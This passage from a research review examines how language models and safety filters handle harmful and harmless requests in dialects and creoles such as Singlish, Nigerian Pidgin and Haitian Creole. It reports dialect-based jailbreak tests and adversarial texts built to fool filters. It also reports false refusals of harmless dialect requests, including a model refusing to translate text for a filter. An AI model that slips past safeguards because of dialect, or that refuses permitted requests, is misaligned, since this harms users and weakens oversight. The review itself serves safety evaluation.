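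These low rates suggest that current models seldom give a harmful answer just because a request is in dialect. But each figure combines all six varieties, and almost half of the collection is in standard Arabic. The 500 requests were also sampled across dialects and types of harm, and the models did not receive each request in every dialect, so the test can't show how responses to the same request vary along the continuum.

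### Chinese, German and two pairs of relatives

Plain translation into Chinese varieties also had little effect. In *What Drives Dialectal Jailbreaks?*, Xu (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to GPT-4o and DeepSeek-Reasoner in English, Mandarin, Shanghainese, Cantonese and classical Chinese, an old literary language. An AI model translated the requests, and GPT-4o judged the replies. Xu ran the English and Mandarin tests three times.

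| Harmful-answer rate | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0% to 2% | 2% |
| Mandarin | 2% to 6% | 2% |
| Shanghainese | 2% | 4% |
| Cantonese | 2% | 0% |
| Classical Chinese | 2% | 8% |

The highest rate, 8%, is four replies out of 50, with a 95% range of roughly 3% to 19%. GPT-4o's rate in Mandarin varied by 4 points between runs, as much as most of the differences between varieties. The test rules out a large effect of dialect in these two models but could easily miss a small one. The Cantonese and Shanghainese translations may also have been too close to Mandarin, as machine translations into Cantonese were in the exercise by Vij and colleagues. Xu also found that disguising the intent of a request mattered far more than the dialect.

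More surprisingly, some models gave harmful answers less often when requests were in Swiss German than when they were in German. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) tested several open models on harmful requests generated from common templates in up to 60 languages. Apertus, a Swiss model, gave harmful answers to 16.7% of the German requests and 11.2% of the Swiss German ones. The rates were 16.9% and 9.1% for Olmo, and 13.1% and 10.2% for Llama.

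Poorer comprehension could explain the lower rates of harmful replies in Swiss German, since the variety has no standard spelling and the measure counts a confused reply as harmless. The lower rates therefore don't show that the models are safer in Swiss German. Bosnian and Croatian, two standard languages whose speakers understand each other easily, had nearly equal rates, so the gap between German and Swiss German is less likely to be noise.

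A real message in dialect is also likely to mention local groups and events. Neuwinger and colleagues tested the effect of such references separately by putting them into the translated requests. On one of their two request sets, this lowered the harmful-answer rate in five of seven models, so local content doesn't generally weaken refusal.

Larger differences appear between languages that have a well-resourced relative. Ivanova's compliance rates were 24.7% for Belarusian, a close relative of Russian, and 92.0% for Tajik, a close relative of Persian. Tajik's Cyrillic script or its shortage of text could explain the difference, but Ivanova didn't test Persian, so the study can't isolate the effect of script. Sending the same requests in Persian, in Tajik, and in Tajik respelled in the Persian script would help separate the two explanations.

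Neuwinger and colleagues found some further evidence that Belarusian is relatively safe. Their three models gave harmful answers to 17.3%, 16.5% and 8.5% of the Belarusian requests, similar to or lower than their rates in German.

Current evidence suggests that using a dialect that shares a script with a well-resourced standard language has small and irregular effects on how often models give harmful answers. If refusal drops suddenly, it probably does so farther from the standard, where a language uses a different script from its relative or has very little text of its own. Researchers haven't tested enough varieties in between to locate such a drop.

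### False refusals of dialect speakers

Models could also refuse harmless requests more often when they are written in dialect. A model might misread an ordinary phrase as something dangerous, or associate the dialect with bad intentions. The second possibility is plausible because *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) found that models show bias against dialect speakers by assigning them traits such as being uneducated. The study didn't test whether this bias leads to refusals.

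*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) tested false refusal with 2,219 harmless prompts, each asking the model to complete the beginning of a Wikipedia sentence about gender, race, religion or politics. It compared users who stated an identity, such as "I'm Black Male", with users whose instructions contained features of African American English or Singlish. It also included instructions in standard English with no stated identity.

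Qwen-3-VL-8B refused none of the prompts. Gemma-3-12B failed to complete 1,743 across the six versions, but it refused only 38 of these outright. The rest got what the researchers call soft refusals, such as a request for the full prompt.

| Instruction to Gemma | Soft refusals | Share of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard English, user states that he is Black | 630 | 28% |
| African American English | 116 | 5% |
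| Standard English, no stated identity | 95 | 4% |
| Singlish | 16 | 1% |

Haq and Saldías conclude that dialect acts as a "jailbreak", a way around safety training. Their results don't support this for African American English, which drew slightly more soft refusals than plain standard English. The large drop in refusals appears only when African American English is compared with a stated Black identity. The instruction that stated an identity also mentioned the user's job and asked for help, so it differed from the plain version in more than race. However, versions that stated a different race had the same extra wording, and Gemma refused significantly more often when the user said he was Black than when he said he was White.

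Singlish drew fewer refusals than standard English, but the dialect cues were artificial. The researchers drafted the cues with the help of a language model and used one fixed instruction per dialect. The instruction began "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this" for African American English and "Eh, I need help with this leh" for Singlish. The sentence to complete stayed in standard English.

With only one instruction per dialect, the effect of the dialect can't be separated from the effect of the instruction's wording. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) found that, on a task that involved judging offensive text, several models refused more often when the instruction left them free not to answer. Many of Gemma's soft refusals were probably reactions to an incomplete-looking sentence, and a slightly clearer instruction might have prevented them.

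Fewer false refusals can also be a warning sign. If an unfamiliar variety lowers the internal score of every request, harmless requests that were just above the refusal threshold will get answers, but so will some harmful ones. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the first effect. GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts in English, most of them about race or ethnicity, and none in Swahili. Gemini refused none in either language. The paper attributes the refusals to particular English words, which fits the wording account, but a weaker signal in Swahili would produce the same difference.

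Misunderstanding may lead to wrong answers more often than to refusals. Coggins and colleagues noticed that models rarely indicated they hadn't understood a question. One model mistook the West African exclamation *chai* for a scientist's name.

No published test appears to cover harmful requests in African American English, so it is unknown whether the dialect affects how often models refuse them. Such a test should report both the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless ones refused, as *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) recommends for Arabic. If both shares fell in a dialect, the model would probably be less cautious in general. If only the first fell, the model would be worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

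## Filters that screen prompts and replies

Many services back up a chatbot's own refusals with a filter, a separate classifier that checks the user's prompt before the model receives it, the reply before it reaches the user, or both. Developers train the filter on separate data, so it may work poorly in a creole that the chatbot handles well. But if the model answers a harmful Tok Pisin request in English instead of refusing, a filter that checks replies can catch the answer even if the filter works only in English.

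Filters can miss harmful text or flag harmless text. For the user, the second error is much like a false refusal by the model itself.

### How one threshold gives different errors

Most filters give each text a score and flag it if the score reaches a threshold, often 0.5. Suppose a filter scores 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts in English, and the same prompts in a creole.

| Score | English, harmful | English, harmless | Creole, harmful | Creole, harmless |
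|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 2 | 80 | 15 | 75 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 8 | 12 | 30 | 17 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 20 | 6 | 30 | 6 |
| 0.7 or more | 70 | 2 | 25 | 2 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the filter wrongly flags 8 harmless prompts in each language but misses 10 harmful prompts in English and 45 in the creole. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 for the creole cuts the misses to 15 and raises the wrong flags to 25. That is probably an improvement, but both numbers are still worse than in English at 0.5. The scores of harmful and harmless prompts overlap more in the creole, and changing the threshold does not reduce that overlap.

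Real filters show both problems. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested five open filters in eleven languages, using hateful statements without slurs or insults and harmless statements that resemble hate speech, such as replies that quote an insult to condemn it. One filter, a toxicity classifier, typically scored the harmless statements 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. With a threshold of 0.5 in both languages, it missed 54% of the hateful statements in French and 25% in Portuguese, and wrongly flagged 42% of the harmless ones in French and 58% in Portuguese. Setting a separate threshold for each language would not have made it reliable, because in both languages it ranked hateful statements above harmless ones only slightly more often than chance.

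### Over-flagging and under-protection

The best-known evidence that filters over-flag a dialect is now dated. Sabadin and colleagues recount two studies from 2019. Sap and colleagues found that classifiers trained on common hate-speech datasets labelled tweets in African American English offensive up to twice as often as other tweets. Part of the bias came from the people who had labelled the training data. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when they were told which dialect it was probably in. Davidson and colleagues trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets and found the same kind of bias in all five.

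The newer tests by Sabadin and colleagues show that current filters have trouble classifying harmless text that looks like hate speech. The tests include no dialect of English, so they can't show whether these filters still over-flag African American English. The table gives results for three filters built on language models.

| | English: harmless flagged | English: hate missed | Arabic: harmless flagged | Arabic: hate missed | Romanised Hindi: harmless flagged | Romanised Hindi: hate missed |
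|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 41% | 15% | 43% | 50% | 23% | 72% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 26% | 9% | 29% | 63% | 20% | 77% |
| PolyGuard 7B | 61% | 1% | 69% | 16% | 57% | 40% |

Of the eleven languages, romanised Hindi is the most like a creole with unstable spelling. The three filters missed more hate in it than in any other language. All three also wrongly flagged the fewest harmless statements in it, so counting only false flags would make it look like the best-treated language. Their AUC was 0.54, close to chance, although native speakers told hateful and harmless statements apart well. The larger Qwen3Guard was clearly better than the smaller one in English, but it missed slightly more hate than the smaller one in romanised Hindi and considerably more in Arabic.

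Developers built these three filters to judge chatbot requests, which is a somewhat different task from detecting hate speech on social media. The researchers founded or advise a company that sells moderation tools, and they argue for that company's approach, but they tested only open filters on public data.

Filters can also over-flag text in unfamiliar languages. *Benchmarking LLM Guardrails in Handling Multilingual Toxicity* (Yang, Roth and colleagues, 2024) tested four filters that are now old. One, Aegis-Defensive, flagged many harmless prompts in Bengali and Swahili. On a different test set of only harmful prompts, it scored higher outside English (73.1) than in English (67.6), probably because it flagged so much.

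### Thirteen filters in Singlish

*Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) presents RabakBench, the most detailed test of filters in a contact language. The benchmark was built for Singapore and has 1,341 examples in Singlish, each translated into Chinese, Malay and Tamil.

The team started with comments from local web forums and rewrote some of them as requests. They then had one language model write Singlish texts designed to fool five existing filters, while a second model suggested improvements. A person discarded the texts that made no sense or didn't sound local. These adversarial texts make up 293 examples, just over a fifth of the total.

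Six people fluent in Singlish first judged 50 of the examples for hate, insults, sexual content, violence, self-harm and other misconduct. The team compared six language models with these judgments and chose the three that agreed most closely with the human consensus (Cohen's kappa of 0.68 to 0.72). This agreement is substantial, but it was measured on only 50 examples. The three models then labelled the whole set by majority vote.

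Over three rounds, language professionals agreed on 20 example translations from Singlish into each language, which GPT-4o Mini then used as a guide to translate the rest. In Malay, the professionals often replaced standard spellings with colloquial ones to keep the tone of the Singlish. Reviewers rated 200 machine translations in each language out of 5. The Chinese (3.83) and Malay (4.09) translations came close to the human-approved ones, but the Tamil translations scored only 2.49.

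Chua and colleagues report F1, which combines the two kinds of error:

F1 = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + missed + wrongly flagged)

For the invented filter above with a threshold of 0.5, F1 would be 91 out of 100 in English and 67 in the creole. These are the results for eight of the 13 filters:

| | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 81.7 | 86.6 | 81.6 | 76.7 |
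| Qwen3Guard 8B | 79.0 | 82.5 | 84.3 | 83.3 |
| WildGuard 7B | 78.9 | 68.8 | 39.0 | 2.3 |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 66.5 | 0.6 | 18.5 | 0.6 |
| LlamaGuard 4 12B | 60.5 | 54.2 | 65.9 | 73.8 |
| LlamaGuard 3 8B | 54.8 | 53.1 | 52.8 | 46.8 |
| DuoGuard 0.5B | 42.3 | 58.2 | 36.2 | 43.5 |
| Perspective API | 37.8 | 50.5 | 24.3 | 1.0 |

The other five filters' average scores across the four languages were 69.5 for Google Cloud Model Armor, 66.2 for Azure AI Content Safety, 51.6 for PolyGuard 0.5B, 51.1 for OpenAI Moderation and 31.7 for ShieldGemma.

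Filters work better in Singlish than their four-language averages suggest. Chua and colleagues compare WildGuard's average of 47.3 with its earlier score of 86.1 on standard English tests. Most of that drop comes from Malay and Tamil, and WildGuard lost only about 7 points in Singlish. It and the AWS filter seem to rely heavily on English, and much of their ability in English carries over to Singlish.

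The high F1 scores are weak evidence that the filters handle harmless Singlish well, because about 77% of the examples are harmful. A filter that flagged every text would have an F1 of about 87, higher than any score in the table. For example, most of the filters treated a common Singlish expression of frustration, about jumping onto the train tracks, as a serious sign of self-harm.

The comparison also somewhat favors certain filters. Four of the 13 (AWS, Azure, OpenAI and LlamaGuard 3) were among the five that the adversarial texts were written to fool, which probably lowered their scores. gpt-oss-safeguard had an advantage because its instructions were the benchmark's own definitions of harm. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) points out that forum comments are mostly people talking to each other, so RabakBench may not predict how well a filter handles requests to a chatbot.

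### Nigerian Pidgin on social media

The evidence on Nigerian Pidgin also comes from social media. For *AfriHate* (Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues, 2025), native speakers labelled tweets in 15 African languages as hateful, abusive or neutral. The Pidgin set has 10,599 tweets, and its annotators agreed moderately well (a multi-annotator kappa of 0.65).

The researchers scored models with macro F1, which averages F1 over the three labels. The best classifier trained on the tweets scored 69.2 in Pidgin, the second lowest of the 15 languages and well below the average of 78.2. GPT-4o, with no training on the tweets and no examples, scored 65.9 in Pidgin, slightly above its own average of 62.7. Pidgin's resemblance to English probably helps a general model, but training on thousands of labelled tweets helped much less in Pidgin than in most of the other languages.

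Hate was the hardest label to classify, with F1 for hateful Pidgin tweets between 49 and 57, depending on the model. Some of the Pidgin data may be close to standard English, since the example printed in the paper would pass as an ordinary English sentence. Muhammad and colleagues advise against using models trained on their data to remove posts automatically, and want native or near-native speakers to check the results.

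Their data also show why lists of bad words work poorly in Nigeria, where *aboki* means "friend" in the north but can be an insult in the south.

Scores on collections like this are probably too high, because hateful posts are far rarer on a real platform. *NaijaHate* (Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues, 2024) measured the difference on Nigerian Twitter, where 77% of tweets were in English and 7% in Pidgin. In a labelled random sample of 30,000 tweets, only 49 (0.16%) were hateful.

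When harmful texts are rare, even a low rate of false flags can produce far more wrong flags than correct ones. At a threshold of 0.5, the hypothetical filter catches 55% of harmful texts in the creole and wrongly flags 8% of harmless ones. If 16 of 10,000 posts were hateful, it would catch about 9 of them and wrongly flag about 800 others.

Tonneau and colleagues used average precision, which summarises how many of the flagged tweets are really hateful across all possible thresholds.

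| | Tweets selected by filters as likely hate | Random tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Best classifiers trained on Nigerian tweets | 89% to 90% | 34% |
| Perspective API | 60% | 4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 60% | 3% |

A classifier trained on American posts flagged a Hausa greeting that means "how are you" because one of its words is spelled like an American slur. Tonneau and colleagues' own Nigerian model could not, at any threshold, catch more than half of the hateful tweets while keeping more than half of its flags correct. They suggest using such a model to choose posts for people to review. Reviewing the 1% of tweets the model ranks highest, about 9,200 a day, would catch about 60% of the hateful ones.

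These estimates are rough because the random sample had only 49 hateful tweets, and the study doesn't report Pidgin separately. The models in both studies are also old. RabakBench and the tests by Sabadin and colleagues have since covered newer filters, but none of those filters seems to have a published score for Nigerian Pidgin.

### Filters that follow a written policy

Some newer filters take a written policy as part of their input, so a service in Haiti or Nigeria could state its own rules without training a new filter. Abdullahi and colleagues tested this idea in January 2026 with UbuntuGuard, their benchmark in Akan, Ewe, Hausa, Igbo, Luganda, Nyanja, Swahili, Xhosa, Yoruba and Zulu.

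Each test item has a policy of five to eight rules and a conversation in which the chatbot either follows them all or breaks at least one. The researchers compared three set-ups: everything in English, an English policy with a conversation in an African language, and everything in the African language. They tested eight filters and seven general-purpose models. The table shows F1 scores for nine of these 15 systems.

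| | Type | All English | English policy, African-language conversation | All in the African language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Filter with fixed categories | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General | 96.2 | 77.3 | 69.7 |
| DynaGuard 8B | Filter that takes a policy | 82.1 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | Filter that takes a policy | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss 20B | General | 98.5 | 81.4 | 75.4 |
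| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | Filter that takes a policy | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| gpt-oss 120B | General | 94.2 | 80.3 | 64.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | General | 98.5 | 87.6 | 76.5 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 671B | General | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |

General models usually beat the specialised filters, which Abdullahi and colleagues call a "specialization paradox". They suggest broad training in following instructions is better preparation for interpreting a policy than training only on safety. They also think heavy safety training may tie a large model to English patterns of harm, which would explain why gpt-oss-safeguard 120B did so much worse than the general version when everything was in an African language.

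Much of the paradox arises because filters with fixed categories were trained to detect particular kinds of harm, while the test measured whether they could tell if a chatbot had broken a particular rule. Llama Guard 3 was already far behind Llama 3.1 in English, so language can't be the main cause. Results are mixed among models designed to take a policy as input. The 20B gpt-oss-safeguard beat its general version in both African-language set-ups, and DynaGuard beat Llama 3.1 when everything was in the African language.

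Eleven of the 15 models did better with the policy in English than in the language of the conversation, which may be the more useful result for creoles. A service could therefore write its rules in English and apply them to messages in Tok Pisin or Haitian Creole. Machine translation may have exaggerated the advantage of English, because in several languages the policies translated much less well than the conversations. The researchers removed pairs with low translation scores, but they based the cutoff on native speakers' checks of only 20 pairs in each of four languages.

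### Translating into English before filtering

A service could also translate each message into English and run an English filter on the result. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), by researchers at Meta and two universities, tested this in 17 languages, none of them a creole. In 16 of them, it compared the best combination of translator and English classifier with the best classifier that worked directly on the original text but had no training on that kind of data. Translation did better in 13. Choosing the best combination after the test favours translation somewhat, but translation still did better in 12 of the 16 with one fixed multilingual classifier.

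For seven languages, the researchers could compare translation with a classifier trained on data like the test data, and translation outperformed the classifier in only three. Training on good local data is therefore usually better than translating, but few creoles have such data.

Translation helped more in languages with more text online and better translation systems, so it helps least where filters are weakest. Haitian Creole is therefore a better candidate for translation than Tok Pisin, and both are better candidates than creoles that translation systems barely cover. The translation is also out of the creole, which current models do better than translating into it.

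Slang and insults are harder to translate. *Translate, then Detect* notes that slurs often have no direct equivalent in another language, and *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) warns that meaning can drift in translation, especially in dialect and mixed-language text. Chua and colleagues found that most standard translation models either softened toxic Singlish or got its slang wrong. A softened insult may pass the English filter. The filter could also flag harmless text, because a literal translation of the Singlish expression about train tracks would still look like a sign of self-harm.

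When the Meta team used Llama 3.1 as the translator, the model's safety training sometimes made it refuse to translate toxic text, which left the filter with nothing to check. Further training on translation fixed the refusals and improved detection in better-resourced languages, but it could make detection worse in low-resource ones. A service could treat a refusal to translate as a warning sign and send the original message to a human reviewer who speaks the language.

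## Training a model to be safe in a creole

A filter doesn't change the chatbot's own behaviour. Developers can also train the model to refuse harmful requests in a creole, as a team in Singapore has done for Singlish. A separate study, which shares an author with the Singlish work, shows why extra training might be needed.

### Toxic replies in Singlish

*Toxicity Red-Teaming* (Hu, Hee and colleagues, 2025) tested six models in English, Singlish, Chinese, Malay and Tamil. Its dataset, SGToxicGuard, has between 1,581 and 2,563 hateful statements per language. In one task, the model replied to a person who had just made such a statement. In another, it had to turn the statement into a tweet. GPT-4o Mini judged whether the outputs were hateful, and agreed with human judgments on 93% of a sample of 400.

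In conversation, hateful replies were rare. Five of the models gave them less than 2.5% of the time in Singlish. The exception was SeaLLM, a model built for Southeast Asian languages, at 8.8%. The tweets were much worse:

| Hateful tweets | English | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-Lion | 10.2% | 17.6% | 23.3% | 28.2% | 33.8% |
| SeaLLM | 9.4% | 59.6% | 42.8% | 39.0% | 36.5% |
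| Mistral 7B | 11.9% | 57.1% | 53.5% | 49.5% | 60.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 36.3% | 4.6% | 9.0% | 36.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.2% | 54.3% | 75.3% | 69.6% | 57.0% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 1.5% | 32.2% | 15.0% | 15.6% | 45.0% |
| Average | 11% | 43% | 36% | 35% | 45% |

Singlish is by far the closest of the four languages to English, yet its average is almost as high as Tamil's. Poor comprehension is an unlikely cause. Much of Singlish comes from English and Chinese. Qwen almost never wrote a hateful tweet in English and seldom did in Chinese, but it wrote one for more than a third of the Singlish statements.

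Some of the difference may come from the task. The instruction named the language of the tweet, and a request for Singlish may push a model towards a casual, ruder style. The non-English statements were also adapted to Singapore, so their content doesn't fully match the English ones. The rates varied widely with the number of sample tweets in the prompt. Llama's rate in Singlish was 54% with no samples, 0.4% with one, 77% with two, 0.5% with three and 0.3% with five. The gap between English and Singlish is large enough to take seriously, but the exact figures are unreliable.

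In a third task, models filled a blank in a hateful statement with a social group or chose "I am not sure". Llama named a group 65% of the time in Singlish and 27% in English. Mistral named one 99% of the time in Singlish and 18% in English, but it nearly always picked a racial group. Racial groups came first in the list of options, so Mistral may simply have favoured the early options.

### Learning from pairs and from single replies

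Preference training needs examples of better and worse replies, which are hard to find in a creole. How many a developer needs, and of what kind, depends on the method. For a request x and a reply y, let r measure how much more probable the reply has become since training began:

r(y) = log( p(y|x) / p₀(y|x) )

As before, p comes from the model in training and p₀ from the frozen copy. In this notation, the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO) is

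DPO loss = −log σ( β · [ r(w) − r(l) ] )

Every example must have both a preferred reply, w, and a rejected one, l, to the same request.

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) needs only one reply, with a label of good or bad. Its name comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. In KTO the reference point, z, is an estimate of how far the model as a whole has moved from the frozen copy. With good and bad replies weighted equally, the losses are:

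- Good reply: 1 − σ( β · [ r(y) − z ] )
- Bad reply: 1 − σ( β · [ z − r(y) ] )

Suppose β is 1 and z stays at 0.5. A good reply with r = 0.5 has a loss of 0.5. If training raises r to 2.5, the loss falls to 0.12. For a bad reply that also starts at 0.5, r has to fall to −1.5 for the loss to drop as much. Beyond these values the loss curve flattens, so further training on replies the model has already learned lowers the loss only slightly.

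DPO's loss depends only on the difference in r between the two replies. If r starts at 0 for both, the loss is 0.69. If r then drops to −1 for the good reply and −3 for the bad one, the loss falls to 0.13, even though the model has become less likely to write the good reply.

KTO suits a language with little data because a speaker can label an existing reply as good or bad in seconds, while DPO may require someone to write a second reply to form a pair. KTO can also use a harmless request with a single good answer, which DPO can't use without a worse answer for comparison.

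### Safety training in Singlish

In *Safe at the Margins*, Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025) compared these methods on SEA-Lion, a version of Llama 3 8B adapted to Southeast Asian languages that had no explicit safety training of its own. They made requests by inserting toxic and harmless comments from a popular Singapore forum and local Reddit pages into 21 prompt templates. Ten of the templates drew toxic replies even with harmless comments, so the team used those ten only with toxic comments.

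GPT-4o wrote refusals of the unsafe requests, using a list of harmful Singlish terms. SEA-Lion's original replies to the unsafe requests served as bad examples, and its replies to safe requests served as good ones. The team trained each version of the model on 25,000 examples, half safe and half unsafe where the method allowed it, and tested it on 25,000 others. LionGuard, a filter built for Singlish, detected toxic replies, and separate software detected refusals.

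| | Toxic replies to unsafe requests | Refused, unsafe | Refused, safe | Toxic replies, English test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-Lion before training | 50.5% | 9.3% | 0.2% | 19.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 9.8% | 98.5% | 1.2% | 9.8% |
| KTO alone | 5.5% | 76.5% | 3.4% | 9.4% |
| DPO alone | 7.4% | 92.7% | 69.4% | 6.1% |
| Fine-tuning, then KTO | 8.7% | 99.6% | 1.0% | 5.9% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 8.1% | 99.4% | 24.0% | 5.5% |
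| Fine-tuning, then KTO on unsafe requests only | 8.4% | 99.3% | 30.6% | 4.5% |

Supervised fine-tuning produced most of the safety improvement. KTO raised the refusal rate in Singlish by only about one percentage point, but it also cut toxic replies on the English test from 9.8% to 5.9%. DPO gave similar safety results but made the model refuse about a quarter of the safe requests.

Lim and colleagues conclude that KTO is better than DPO, but the last row shows that the advantage comes from the data. Without the safe requests, KTO caused more false refusals than DPO. A model trained only on requests it should refuse gets no examples of when to answer. The team could have given DPO safe requests too, by pairing each normal answer with an unnecessary refusal, which is easy to generate. They didn't test this, and DPO might have done as well with safe requests.

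They also tried KTO-S, a variant that changes how z enters the formula. It made training more stable, but after fine-tuning, KTO-S led to more false refusals than ordinary KTO (4.1%).

The paper's headline figure is a 99% reduction in toxicity, but in these results toxic replies fell from 50.5% to 8.7%, a reduction of 83%. The 99% seems to describe refusals, which rose from 9.3% to 99.6%, so the share of replies that weren't refusals fell by over 99%. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, repeats the 99% as a toxicity figure.

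The true reduction may be larger than 83%. If the model refused 99.6% of unsafe requests and 8.7% of its replies were toxic, then at least 8.3% of the replies were counted as both refusals and toxic. LionGuard may have wrongly flagged refusals that mention the offensive comment, although a reply could also open with a refusal and then turn toxic. The published numbers don't distinguish these cases, so someone would have to read a sample of the replies.

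The loss in helpfulness was modest, as far as the team measured it. False refusals stayed at 1%, and the average score on six general benchmarks fell by 2.9%. All of that drop came from one test of following instructions, where the score fell from 78.7 to 71.5. These benchmarks are not in Singlish, so a user in Singapore might notice a change that the scores don't reflect. The test requests also came from the same forums as the training data, and training on forum insults may do little to make the model safer on requests about weapons or fraud.

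### Hausa and the cost of refusing

Lemofouet and colleagues had much more trouble in their October 2026 study. Hausa isn't a creole, but it is a useful comparison because the model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, could barely write it. The team translated 10,000 English prompts with better and worse replies into Hausa. For 3,000 "gold" examples, people corrected the grammar and formality, restored harmful meaning that the translation had softened, and replaced Western settings with local ones. The other 7,000 "silver" examples were raw machine translations.

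The team fine-tuned the model on either the gold set alone or both sets, then applied DPO. They used Gemini to score the model's responses to 500 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. Helpfulness and refusal quality are scored from 0 to 1, with 0.5 for partly helpful answers and medium-quality refusals.

| | False refusals | Helpfulness | Quality of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% | 0.26 | 0.02 |
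| Fine-tuning, gold | 40.5% | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Fine-tuning, gold and silver | 24.5% | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Gold, then DPO | 11.0% | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| Gold and silver, then DPO | 11.0% | 0.24 | 0.04 |

Fine-tuning taught the model to refuse in readable Hausa, but the model also refused many harmless prompts. As in Singlish, the likely cause is that all the training prompts belonged to categories of harm, so the training data had no examples of ordinary requests being answered.

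The results cast doubt on Lemofouet and colleagues' conclusion that DPO teaches a model when to refuse, after fine-tuning has taught it how. After DPO, every score is almost back to where it was before any training, and the sample replies look like the untrained model's, with repeated fragments of the prompt and some answers in Chinese. DPO seems to have erased the fine-tuning, or the DPO stage may not have started from the fine-tuned weights. The recorded refusal rate was 100% throughout, but several of the printed replies to harmful prompts contain no refusal.

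Even the better helpfulness scores are probably too high. One harmless prompt was a question about *dahu*, a Hausa food made from millet. A fine-tuned model replied fluently that *dahu* was an organisation that looks after animals, and Gemini rated the answer helpful.

Adding the silver data improved fine-tuning on every measure, so a team with a small set of corrected examples should probably keep its rough ones too. But the study can't show whether quantity matters more than quality, because no model was trained on silver data alone. In Hindi, though, 40,000 filtered examples did at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones, according to the review of 50 studies.

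General benchmarks may not reveal a loss of fluency. In *DiaLLM*, Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) trained models to write Australian, Indian and Northern British English. Preference training visibly changed how the models wrote but barely changed their benchmark scores. The method that most directly maximised an automatic count of dialect features didn't produce the text that people found most dialectal. Speakers of a creole would therefore have to read a model's refusals to check whether they are fluent.

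### Whether training in one language carries over

Creole training data would matter less if refusals learned in English carried over to other languages on their own. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) tested this in 12 European languages. They used DPO on different mixtures of languages to retrain two Llama 3.1 models to refuse, after another developer had removed the models' refusal direction. The table gives harmful-answer rates averaged separately over the six lower-resource languages (Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian) and the other six.

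| Training data | 8B, high-resource | 8B, lower-resource | 70B, high-resource | 70B, lower-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| English only | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Six high-resource languages | 2.6% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| All except English | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| All twelve, equally | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that training in English alone is not enough. That is fair for the larger model, which still gave harmful answers to 19.8% of the Slovenian requests after English-only training. But English training removed most of the harmful answers in every language, and in the smaller model it worked better for the lower-resource languages than training on all twelve. The twelve-language set also had twelve times as many examples, so its success with the larger model may be partly due to the extra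 data.

The test probably overstates how well refusal transfers. Both models had been through Meta's safety training before they lost the refusal direction, so the English examples may have restored refusal behavior the models already had in other languages. The training and test requests also came from the same generator. Even Latvian has official status, schools and a fixed spelling, which Nigerian Pidgin lacks.

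Other teams use English as an anchor but still include the target language. *Who Transfers Safety?* describes translating 802 harmful English requests and their safe replies into languages such as Bengali and Thai, then training on the matched pairs. For a creole, this method depends on translations that keep the harmful meaning. The review of 50 studies also lists a method that makes a model's internal representations of different languages more similar without using any replies in the target language.

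Adapting a model to a new language can also make it less safe. The review cites experiments in which fine-tuning on new or artificial languages weakened refusal even when all the text was harmless. A developer who teaches a model Haitian Creole should therefore retest its refusals, including in English.

### Lexifiers and sister creoles

A developer with no safety data in Haitian Creole might train on French, its lexifier, and one with no Bislama data might train on Tok Pisin, a related creole. None of the studies described here trained a model to refuse in a lexifier or related creole and then tested it in the target creole.

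The closest evidence is for transfer in the opposite direction, from Singlish to English. Safety training in Singlish cut SEA-Lion's toxic replies on an English test by more than two thirds. Safety training can evidently transfer from a contact language to its lexifier, at least when the two are as close as Singlish and English and the model is more proficient in the lexifier.

The European results are mixed on whether safety training carries over better between related languages. Spanish and Portuguese had similar rates of harmful answers under the same training, as did Polish and Czech. But after English-only training, the larger model gave harmful answers to 3.2% of the Czech requests and 13.5% of the Slovak ones, even though Czech and Slovak speakers understand each other easily. A model could likewise be less safe in a creole than in its lexifier.

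Safety training in French would probably make a model somewhat safer in Haitian Creole, because safety training in almost any language seems to help in others. It is harder to tell whether French would help more than an unrelated language. To find out, researchers could train one copy of a model on French safety examples and another on the same number of German ones, then test both in Haitian Creole, including comprehension checks and harmless requests. Any advantage for the French-trained copy would come from French's relationship to Haitian Creole.

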